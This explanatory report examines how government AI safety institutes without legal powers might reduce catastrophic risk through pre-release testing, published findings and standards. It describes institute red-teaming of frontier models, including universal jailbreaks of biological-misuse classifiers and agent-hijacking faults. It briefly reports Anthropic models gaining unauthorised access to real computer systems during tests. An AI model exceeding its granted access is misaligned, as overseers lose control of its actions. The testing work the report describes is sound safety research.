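# How government AI safety institutes without legal powers might reduce catastrophic risk

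## Institutes without legal powers, and what a theory of change must show

A government AI safety institute is a public body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence for safety or security. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other countries have followed. Most cannot order a company to do anything. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) decides whether to let an institute test a model before release and whether to fix any faults the testers find.

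Governments set up the institutes largely because they worried about catastrophic risk, the chance of very large and hard-to-reverse harm such as mass-casualty weapons, crippling cyberattacks or loss of control over AI systems. It is not obvious that a body that can only test, advise and publish does much to reduce this risk. Anyone who claims that it does needs a theory of change, an explicit account of how the body's work causes the intended outcome, with each step open to checking by outsiders.

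### How the type arose

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. It then turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit it hosted at Bletchley in November. Participants at the summit signed a declaration that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, from deliberate misuse and from unintended problems of control, and that these risks are of special concern in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The United States also announced its own institute that November, and Japan established one in February 2024.

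Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) compared these three bodies in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* and found that each has technical staff inside government, a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. Their work centres on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves across many tasks. These typically examine whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, whether it can act without supervision, and how easily a user can get round its safeguards. The institutes also do research, work on standards, and cooperate with industry and with each other.

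By the autumn of 2024, only one of the three institutes, the British one, had published significant work on concrete evaluations. The American institute had detailed plans, and the Japanese one had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and would use evaluations from its partners abroad.

Araujo and colleagues regard the lack of legal powers as partly an advantage. A small body of specialists can hire well and move fast without the procedures that come with deciding who gets what, and it stays out of some political fights. This is a reasonable argument about the quality of an institute's work, but it doesn't address whether anyone acts on that work. They also record criticisms that institutes are too narrowly specialised, overlap with existing standards bodies, and are close to industry in a way that might affect their impartiality.

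The institutes' names have changed more than their legal position. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (UK AISI covers both names). In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. NIST later also dropped "safety" from the name of the associated consortium, which has more than 280 organisations, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). By late 2026 the US centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

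Some of these changes go beyond the name. On its page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST asks it to evaluate "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. NIST does not list loss of control, which the Bletchley signatories had named. NIST also asks the centre to represent US interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Reducing catastrophic risk is therefore at most one of the centre's aims, and success at another could work against it.

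### Hosts, money and legal footing

| Body | Host | Founding date | Budget or staff | Legal basis | Power to demand information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | November 2023 | £100 million until 2030, dozens of researchers (2024 figures) | Government announcement | No regulatory powers; access by agreement |
| US centre (CAISSI) | NIST, Department of Commerce | November 2023 | $10 million a year | No statute of its own; bill before Congress | No regulatory powers; access by agreement |
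| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | February 2024 | Unclear in 2024 | Government decision, under the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | No regulatory powers |
| Singapore's institute | Digital Trust Centre | Designation in May 2024 | $37 million set-up funding in 2022 | Designation of an existing body | None reported |
| South Korea's institute | Minister of Science and ICT responsible | November 2024 | – | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Government inspections; no separate power reported for the institute |
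| Canada's institute | No public details by August 2024 | Funding announcement in April 2024 | C$50 million | Unclear in 2024 | None reported |
| *For contrast:* EU AI Office | European Commission | Early 2024 | €46.5 million set-up funding | EU AI Act | Yes, and it can propose fines |

India and Australia set up their institutes later, so neither was among the seven jurisdictions that Araujo and colleagues counted in 2024. The seventh was France, which had an AI Evaluation Center. Araujo and colleagues expected a second wave of institutes to put more weight on innovation and benefits, which might appeal to developing countries. They pointed to India, where the people consulted were thinking mainly of health, education and agriculture but accepted that safety mattered. They didn't count China's AI Safety Network because the government seemed to be little involved in it.

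The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), put the US centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That implies roughly $80 million a year for UK AISI. At that rate, the £100 million given in the British figure from 2024 would run out long before 2030, so that figure is either out of date or counts something else.

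The US centre also has no statute establishing it. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said that was too little and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew the right number. By mid-September none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor, though Obernolte thought a combined bill might be eligible for a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

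The executive branch has wide control over the centre. The government hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, the Associated Press (AP) reported, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. A statute would not prevent all of this, but it would at least establish the centre and its tasks in law.

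South Korea's institute has a basis in law, although the law came later. The institute already existed in November 2024, as the Stimson Center notes in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, and the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month later. Accounts of the Act differ on how firmly it establishes the institute. CSET, which published a translation as *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), summarises it as establishing an AI safety research institute. The Stimson Center writes that the minister is to "establish, designate, or operate" one, so the minister could presumably give the role to a different body, but the role itself has a basis in law. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim likewise writes of "legal grounds" for the institute.

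An institute can have a basis in law and still lack legal powers. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that companies face fines for refusing government inspections or violating corrective orders, though the science ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any. Cooley lists the institute separately, among the organisations that the Act creates for governance and promotion. The ministry appears to hold the authority to inspect companies and order corrections, while the institute appears to provide expertise.

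The EU AI Office does the work of both a safety institute and a regulator. It has an AI safety unit, evaluates general-purpose models and represents the EU in the international network that the institutes formed in November 2024. It also regulates the whole European AI market under the EU AI Act, with technical standards to support the rules. Developers have a legal duty to answer its requests for documents, and the office can propose a fine if they do not. UK AISI can make the same requests, but developers have no legal duty to answer them.

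### Regulatory power, information power and influence

Regulatory power is the legal authority to require, forbid or penalise conduct. Information power is the legal authority to demand documents, access or testimony. A body can hold information power without having any authority over what a company does with its product. A body with neither power has only influence, which means that others act on its work because they choose to.

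Two American measures from 2026 that concern the weeks before a model's release show the difference. President Trump's executive order of June 2 directed agencies to design a framework for early government access. Under it, a developer may let officials examine certain frontier models up to 30 days ahead of its other trusted partners. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so this access is voluntary and a developer can withdraw it. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would create information power by making developers hand over the model, information about its training and safety tests, and their deployment plans, as MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill would also create regulatory power, because release would generally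 depend on carrying out the reviewers' recommendations. A developer could still go ahead if the government missed its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension.

Under that bill, the National Security Agency would conduct the reviews and the Commerce Department would write the regulations. In South Korea too, the power to inspect seems to lie outside the institute. Legislators who want binding checks may well assign them to another body, so an institute's best hope of influence may be that this body listens to its advice.

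An institute's influence also depends on the law, even if the institute has no legal powers. Araujo and colleagues argue that being part of government probably helped the institutes negotiate access to leading models, because companies could expect stronger enforcement if they did not cooperate voluntarily. If that is right, an institute loses influence when its government makes clear that it will not enforce cooperation. In the United States, an executive order disclaims licensing and the centre's tasks include resisting foreign regulation, which together suggest that such enforcement is unlikely. Fear of regulation cannot be companies' only reason to cooperate, though. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support, which it would hardly have done if it saw the centre only as a threat.

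### The chain, with numbers

Whatever an institute does, its route to lower risk follows the same general steps. First, the institute produces something usable, such as a test result, a published finding or a draft standard. Then either the developer responds or an actor with leverage does, meaning a regulator, legislature, court, large buyer or insurer that can penalize the developer. The developer then changes its conduct, for example by strengthening a safeguard or holding back a release. Finally, risk falls by more than it would have without the institute's work.

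Suppose an institute tests an unreleased model for help with biological weapons. The numbers here are invented.

- The chance that the testers find a real weakness and describe it usably is 0.8.
- If they do, the chance that the developer takes the finding seriously is 0.5.
- If it does, the chance that it changes the model or the release is 0.4.
- If it does that, the chance that the change lowers risk, and would not have happened without the institute, is 0.5.

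Although each step looked fairly likely, the chance that the whole chain holds is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08, or 8%.

The 8% is the chance of making a difference, and the expected benefit also depends on how large that difference would be. If success would cut the risk of some catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%, the expected reduction is 8% of 0.1 percentage points, or 0.008 percentage points. That may still be worth $10 million a year, given what a catastrophe would cost, so a low probability at the end of the chain is not in itself an argument against having an institute.

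The gain depends on which link improves. Perfecting the institute's work would raise the first number from 0.8 to 1, but the total only from 0.08 to 0.10. Doubling the third number, the chance that a developer which has listened also acts, would raise the total to 0.16. More staff and better tests mostly improve the first link. For an institute in Japan or Canada, the first link may be the weak one, since Araujo and colleagues doubted that either had the resources, talent and access to top companies to work at the frontier of evaluations except in partnership with Britain and the United States.

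Multiplying the four numbers is only correct if each is the chance that a link holds given that the earlier ones have held. People tend to estimate each link separately and then multiply, which goes wrong when one cause, such as the developer's attitude, affects several links. Suppose half of all cases involve a cooperative developer, which has a 0.9 chance of taking the finding seriously and, if it does, a 0.7 chance of acting. The other half involve a reluctant developer, for which both chances are 0.1. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.4, but the chance that both links hold is (0.63 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.32, compared with 0.20 from multiplying the averages. This raises the chance that the whole chain holds from 0.08 to 0.128.

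The last link has the opposite effect, because a cooperative developer would quite likely have found and fixed the weakness by itself. Suppose the institute's contribution is decisive with probability 0.2 in the cooperative case and 0.8 in the reluctant one, which again averages 0.5. The total is then 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8) / 2, or about 0.054. The four averages are the same as before, but the answer is a third lower. An institute gets results most easily from the companies that need it least, so a record of friendly cooperation can overstate what it has achieved.

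An institute can pursue six routes at once: private testing, public findings, standards, the agenda of the international network, expertise for a future regulator, and pressure through buyers. If the routes were independent and each had an 8% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be about 39%. They are not independent, because they draw on the same staff and often on the same access to models, and a minister who loses interest can end work on several of them within a week.

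### What counts as evidence

Each link in the theory of change needs its own kind of evidence. For the later links, the best evidence is a change made by someone outside the institute that can be traced to the institute's work. This could be a safeguard that a developer changed after a test, a release that it delayed, or a binding rule or purchasing contract that cites the institute. South Korea's Act mentions the institute, but a law that creates an institute does not show that the institute changed a developer's conduct.

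Meetings, memoranda of understanding, staff numbers, budgets and totals of completed tests show that an institute is in a position to do something. That is part of the first link and is not evidence for the later ones. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. All of that belongs to the first link. NIST also credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements", but it is an interested party and does not say which product improved or how. With those details, the claim would be evidence for the third link.

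Even when a specific change to a model is known, the developer might have made it without the institute. The case that the institute caused the change is stronger if the developer had not known of the fault, if its own testers had looked for it and missed it, or if it had planned to release the model unchanged. Timing alone is weak evidence, since developers revise models constantly in the weeks before release.

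A developer that repairs a fault after a confidential test may never mention it. A lack of public evidence is therefore a weaker reason to doubt private testing than to doubt published warnings, whose effects should be visible if there are any. But confidentiality cannot excuse a lack of evidence indefinitely, because developers and institutes can describe a repair without describing the attack. An institute that had changed many releases over three years would have had good reason to get at least a few of those changes publicly documented.

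## Testing models before release and advising developers in private

Private testing is the most direct of the six routes, because it needs only an institute and a developer. The institute's staff test a model and tell the developer what they found, and the developer repairs any fault before someone exploits it. For this to reduce catastrophic risk, four premises have to hold:

- The developer grants access that is early and deep enough for the testers to find something.
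- The testers find a fault that the developer had missed and would not soon have found anyway.
- The developer repairs the fault, or holds the model back until it can.
- The repair matters for catastrophic risk, which means that somebody could otherwise have used the fault to do enormous harm and has no easy substitute for it.

There is decent evidence from 2025 that testers found faults and developers fixed them. It is much harder to tell how much those fixes reduced catastrophic risk. In September 2026, testers' access to models proved less secure than it had seemed.

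### How an engagement runs

An engagement starts with a voluntary agreement. The US institute reached its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. NIST announced at the time that the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

The institute and the developer then agree on what access the testers will get. Ordinary users reach a model through several layers of protection, such as classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for harmful content) and systems that ban suspicious accounts. A tester with only this access can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or a filter is hiding it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) lists what the company gave UK AISI instead: unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without certain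 guardrails, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off selected protections so that the testers could probe one layer at a time.

Anthropic gave testers about as much access, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It supplied models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against each added layer. They also saw the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could tell how close an attack had come to succeeding. UK AISI says that as a "trusted testing partner" it can also disable developers' filters against hacking.

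The time available for testing depends on the developer, which sets the release date. UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings roughly every week. Anthropic had daily contact with the testers during critical phases. Both companies concluded that testers find more in a long collaboration than in a single evaluation just before launch. President Trump's order of June 2026 sets a maximum of 30 days, which is rather short by that standard.

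The testers report their findings to the developer in private, because publicly describing an unrepaired fault would help attackers. After that, they can only try to persuade the developer to act. The developer may repair the fault, retrain a classifier, watch for attempts to exploit the fault, or decide that the problem isn't worth delaying the release.

### The repairs on record

The accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic each published on 12 September 2025 remain the most detailed public descriptions of what an institute's private findings led to.

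The US centre used early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates software on a user's behalf, to learn how the system worked. After the product's release, the centre's staff attacked it and found two faults that OpenAI describes as novel. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The testers first thought that other protections made the faults useless to attackers. They then combined the faults with a method of hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI repaired both faults within one business day.

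UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat a safeguard across a range of forbidden requests. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked again, producing more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI made engineering changes, changed how it enforced its policies, and trained its classifiers further, but it doesn't say how long the fixes took. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the attacker before they finished.

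Testers from both institutes attacked several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, before and after release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found several kinds of weakness, and Anthropic used the findings to patch or improve its defences, though it doesn't say how many faults they found or how long repairs took. One universal jailbreak exposed a weakness that a whole class of attacks could exploit, so Anthropic restructured the safeguard instead of blocking only that method. Such a redesign is more useful than a patch because it can also stop attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The testers also advised Anthropic on what evidence its assumptions about threats needed, how to monitor models in use and how to respond quickly.

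These accounts come from companies that benefit from looking cooperative, and the institutes' statements add little independent confirmation. NIST (2025) credits the US centre's work with "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also refers readers to the companies' posts. Still, OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent a serious security flaw in a product it was already selling, and the accounts are specific enough that the institutes could have contradicted them.

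There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI would not have found the two faults in ChatGPT Agent in time by itself, because it had already released the product. It is less clear whether the weaknesses in the biological safeguards would have been missed without the institutes, because OpenAI was still developing those safeguards and other people were also attacking them. The company counts more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns, and some of those testers might have found the same weaknesses a little later.

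### Whether the repairs matter for catastrophe

The ChatGPT Agent faults could have hurt many users, but they weren't an obvious path to mass casualties. The biological safeguards relate much more directly to the risks that led governments to set up institutes. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a universal jailbreak would let that person bypass the safeguards meant to block that help.

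But UK AISI's testers had help that a real attacker would not have. OpenAI points out that some of the failures they found would be much harder to find without inside information and with account bans in force. As an invented example, suppose that an outsider would need two years on average to find a particular fault, with the same chance of success every week, and that the developer replaces the safeguard after six months anyway. The outsider would find the fault before then in about 22% of cases, and repairing it would make no difference in the others. Privileged access makes testing efficient, but it also turns up faults that would have stayed hidden, so a count of faults overstates the harm prevented.

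A determined attacker could also switch to another model. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, observed in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that openly distributed models are becoming more capable. Anyone can run such a model without the developer's classifiers, so fixing a hosted model protects the public only until an open model is equally useful for the same purpose. That may take months, which is still worthwhile if defenders use the time.

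The documented repairs also have little to do with loss of control. They strengthened filters and closed security holes, which makes it harder for people to misuse or hijack a model but does not make the model itself more inclined to follow instructions. UK AISI seems well aware of the gap. In a November 2026 letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, it wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. An institute can't recommend a repair that nobody knows how to make, so the useful advice in that situation would be to wait.

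### No documented delay

There is no documented case of a developer delaying or withholding a release because an institute asked it to. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have strengthened safeguards on some releases in response to findings they received from institutes before launch.

Secrecy could hide such a case. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a parliamentary question from January about whether UK AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it tests. If it won't say which models it tests, it is unlikely to announce which ones it wanted to stop. But developers do talk about delays, and a company that had waited at a government's request would have reason to say so, because it would look responsible.

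The delays and withdrawals that became public in 2026 had other causes. In June the US government imposed temporary export restrictions that barred foreign users from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to headlines in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, officials claimed a jailbreak risk, and Anthropic suspended the models for all users. The restrictions ended after the company tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access. This is the clearest case of a government changing a frontier release, and the government used compulsion to do it.

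In September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a proactive step and not a response to a particular risk. He might extend the delay if the company is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Both companies made the decision themselves. Institute findings may have contributed, but neither company is reported to have acted at an institute's request.

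### The American agreements of May 2026

The US centre's access grew in May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) counts these five as all the major American laboratories, but this leaves out Meta.

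The Commerce Department's total of more than 40 assessments is little evidence of repairs, because an assessment can be a long search for faults or a set of capability scores that requires no action from the developer. The public evidence also includes two faults in ChatGPT Agent and findings that Anthropic describes without numbers.

The day before the agreements, journalists reported that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. This fits Araujo and colleagues' argument that companies cooperate partly because they expect stricter rules otherwise, though the companies had presumably been negotiating for longer than a day. Anthropic also kept its agreement during a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply chain risk after it refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. Apparently, a technical body with no powers of its own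 can keep working with a company even when other parts of the same government have lost their working relationship with it.

In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but the mandatory review was not introduced that summer.

### How UK AISI lost access

UK AISI had tested Anthropic's earlier models before release but did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September 2026. Anthropic had relaxed the model's safeguards and offered it only to approved partners. IT Pro, citing the Financial Times, reported that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. The Cabinet Office replied that UK AISI was still working with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

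Parliament had trouble finding out more. On 7 September, the chair of the Business and Trade Committee, Liam Byrne, complained to UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). In a letter to the committee that month, de Zoete acknowledged that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it, The Indian Express reports. De Zoete added that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", as quoted by Mint. That is more modest than claiming to test every important model. Testing such a range might be enough if the missing model resembles one that the institute has tested, but a model with relaxed safeguards and strong hacking abilities is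 an important one to test.

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with UK AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. Two days earlier Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official called it "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". UK AISI had tested Astra before its public release, so if that was the policy, either the US review of Astra finished quickly or officials did not apply the policy to it. A British official confirmed the Politico report to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard.

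American officials had some reason to want time to secure US systems before other governments received models that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. A short head start for one government need not stop the others from testing later. But eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* explains that a late review can still find problems, but not in time for the developer to change the safeguards before launch.

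The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) says that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it. The next day Narayan confirmed that UK AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". This does not prove that OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies covered by the reported request, had resumed full access, because Argon is Google's model. When journalists asked about access, Narayan was confident about testing the latest models but said that a country relying on "someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

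Voluntary access therefore needs the consent of both the developer and its home government. UK AISI had spent three years earning the companies' trust, but that did not protect it from a request by a government it had no influence over. A British law requiring access would help against a reluctant company, but less against an American export ban like the one in June.

Other countries without a leading developer are in the same position, usually with fewer staff and less to offer in return. Singapore's memoranda with developers, for example, do not bind the US government. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic denied European regulators access to an earlier Mythos model, while three Japanese banks reportedly received it after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister, according to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*. The banks wanted the model to defend their systems,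 not to test it for the public. Still, if access depends on diplomacy, an institute in Tokyo or Seoul may gain more access through its foreign ministry than by improving its tests.

### What an institute adds to private evaluators

Developers can also hire or invite private testers. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists UK AISI and the US centre alongside METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own. After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic planned an independent review with METR. An institute's testing adds little if private evaluators would find the same faults.

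An institute's strongest advantage is likely to be its access to secret knowledge. A private biologist can judge whether a model's answer is correct, but may not know which details governments consider most dangerous or what hostile groups are trying to do. Anthropic lists intelligence analysis and threat modelling among the skills that government testers bring. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier for nuclear misuse that the company worked on with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, and now runs on conversations with its models. The NNSA isn't an AI safety institute, though, so a developer can sometimes go straight to the agency that holds the secrets. An institute is most useful where that agency doesn't know enough about AI to run the tests itself. It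 has less to add in a country whose security services won't share what they know with it.

OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead testing because it has "technical expertise, resources, and access that no state can fully replicate". This is a good argument against leaving testing to California or New York. It applies less to METR, because developers can give METR the same access if they want to.

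An institute's public standing is a more distinctive advantage than its ability to publish test results, which METR can also do. Burnham quoted UK AISI's November letter to a parliamentary committee as advice from his own government's experts, and a private evaluator would struggle to get the same hearing. This standing could also matter in private negotiations, since developers know that institute staff can brief a minister.

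An institute is also publicly funded, so a developer can't threaten to stop paying it. This is an advantage over a commercial testing firm that needs repeat business, and a smaller one over a nonprofit that takes no fees from the companies it tests. But every evaluator without legal powers needs the developer's permission to see an unreleased model. An institute that annoys a company may lose access, which would hurt it much as losing a client hurts a firm. UK AISI relies on "trusted relationships", which gives its staff a reason to soften bad news, even if they never do.

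Private evaluators may soon have deeper access than the institutes. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training and internal use, while an institute that arrives weeks before release would see only the finished model. The earlier access would be especially helpful for addressing loss of control, because developers use powerful models internally before releasing them.

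The pledges have the same weakness as an institute's access, because both depend on the companies' consent. Four days after the essay, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and a coalition of other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory, independent audits. KTVU reports that by the end of November Amodei was himself proposing "rigorous, mandatory testing by government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license".

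If private testing became mandatory, institutes could mainly check the work of private evaluators. The White House's new task force has discussed auditors who would report to a company's board while officials could still check compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Private evaluators could then do most of the testing, and an institute could examine their methods, repeat a sample of their tests and run the few that need classified information. A staff of about a hundred could plausibly do that for several developers at once, but it could not follow every model through training. However, an institute's low opinion of an evaluator would not affect a developer unless a law, a regulator or a large customer required the developer to use an evaluator the institute had approved.

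## Publishing findings about models and risks

Besides advising developers in private, an institute can tell everyone else what it has found. This could reduce catastrophic risk in two ways. Customers, legislators or regulators might react to a bad result by making unsafe conduct more expensive for the developer. Or the people who would suffer from an attack might prepare for it, for example by repairing their computer systems before criminals get hold of a similar model. Both depend on the same premises:

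- The institute learns something that isn't already public, or confirms a claim that people had reason to doubt.
- It is free to publish the finding while the finding is still useful.
- The finding reaches somebody who can act on it.
- That reader acts, and the action either changes the developer's conduct or makes the danger smaller.

So far, publishing findings has helped people prepare more than it has pressured developers. In December 2026 Britain's cybersecurity agency told organisations to revisit their risk assessments in response to UK AISI's tests. There is no documented case of a developer changing a model or delaying its release because an institute published findings about it.

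### What makes a published finding effective

Published findings put pressure on a developer only if readers can tell which developer did worse and have either another supplier or some authority over the company. The developer must also expect to lose more from their reaction than from fixing the problem.

Many of the institutes' results put little pressure on developers because they measure capability. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives UK AISI's average pass rates on expert-level hacking tasks: 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The top scores may alarm a security official but attract a customer who wants a capable model. Findings that a developer's safeguards are weak, or that its model attacks people it was told to leave alone, put more pressure on the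 developer because hardly any customer wants a model with those flaws.

Published findings can help readers prepare even if the developer ignores them, as long as readers had underestimated the danger and can do something about it in the time left. These conditions are easier to meet in cybersecurity, where a company can disconnect an exposed server the same day. If an institute reports that models help novices with laboratory work, most readers can't do anything comparable. Those who can act are mainly governments and the firms that sell biological materials.

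AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes advice from INESIA, the French institute, for evaluators with limited resources. They should begin by identifying the decision their work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change that person's next step. By that standard, publishing a finding that wouldn't change anyone's next step doesn't help reduce catastrophic risk, even if it is good science.

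### Claude Mythos Preview and the European banks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Companies have an interest in making their models sound impressive, and most outsiders couldn't check the claim because Anthropic restricted access. The law firm Stephenson Harwood writes that governments thought they needed independent verification. UK AISI could provide this because it had early access to the model and had run the same hacking tests on other models since 2023.

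The most important test in UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

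Ten attempts are enough to show that the model can complete the attack, but too few to show how often. Three successes in 10 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (the 95% confidence interval). GPT-5.5 later completed the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

UK AISI also explained that the simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had got inside, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This was more useful to a bank concerned about the risk than Anthropic's claim alone or press speculation.

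In a letter on 7 July, the European Central Bank's chief supervisor, Claudia Buch, gave euro zone banks until 31 October to submit plans for countering AI-enabled attacks, according to CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. The letter told the 110 banks that the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises directly to protect systems exposed to the internet, repair weaknesses faster and replace ageing technology. The ECB planned no penalties for banks that fail to comply, but it can compare the plans and intervene where it finds gaps, according to InfoCom's Greek-language report *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026).

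There is little evidence that UK AISI's evaluation led to the ECB's demand. CNA connects the demand with Mythos and other recent models and doesn't mention UK AISI. Mondaq's *ECB Requires Significant Institutions To Address AI-enabled Cybersecurity Threats* explains that the ECB was worried about models that find weaknesses and write working attacks at unprecedented speed, which is close to how Anthropic had described Mythos. The Bank of England, the supervisor with the easiest access to UK AISI, took a softer approach. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, called the ECB's warning "sensible" but said of his own approach, "It's not about issuing edicts". If the institute's findings had been driving supervisors' demands, the Bank of England would have been more likely than the ECB to set the first deadline.

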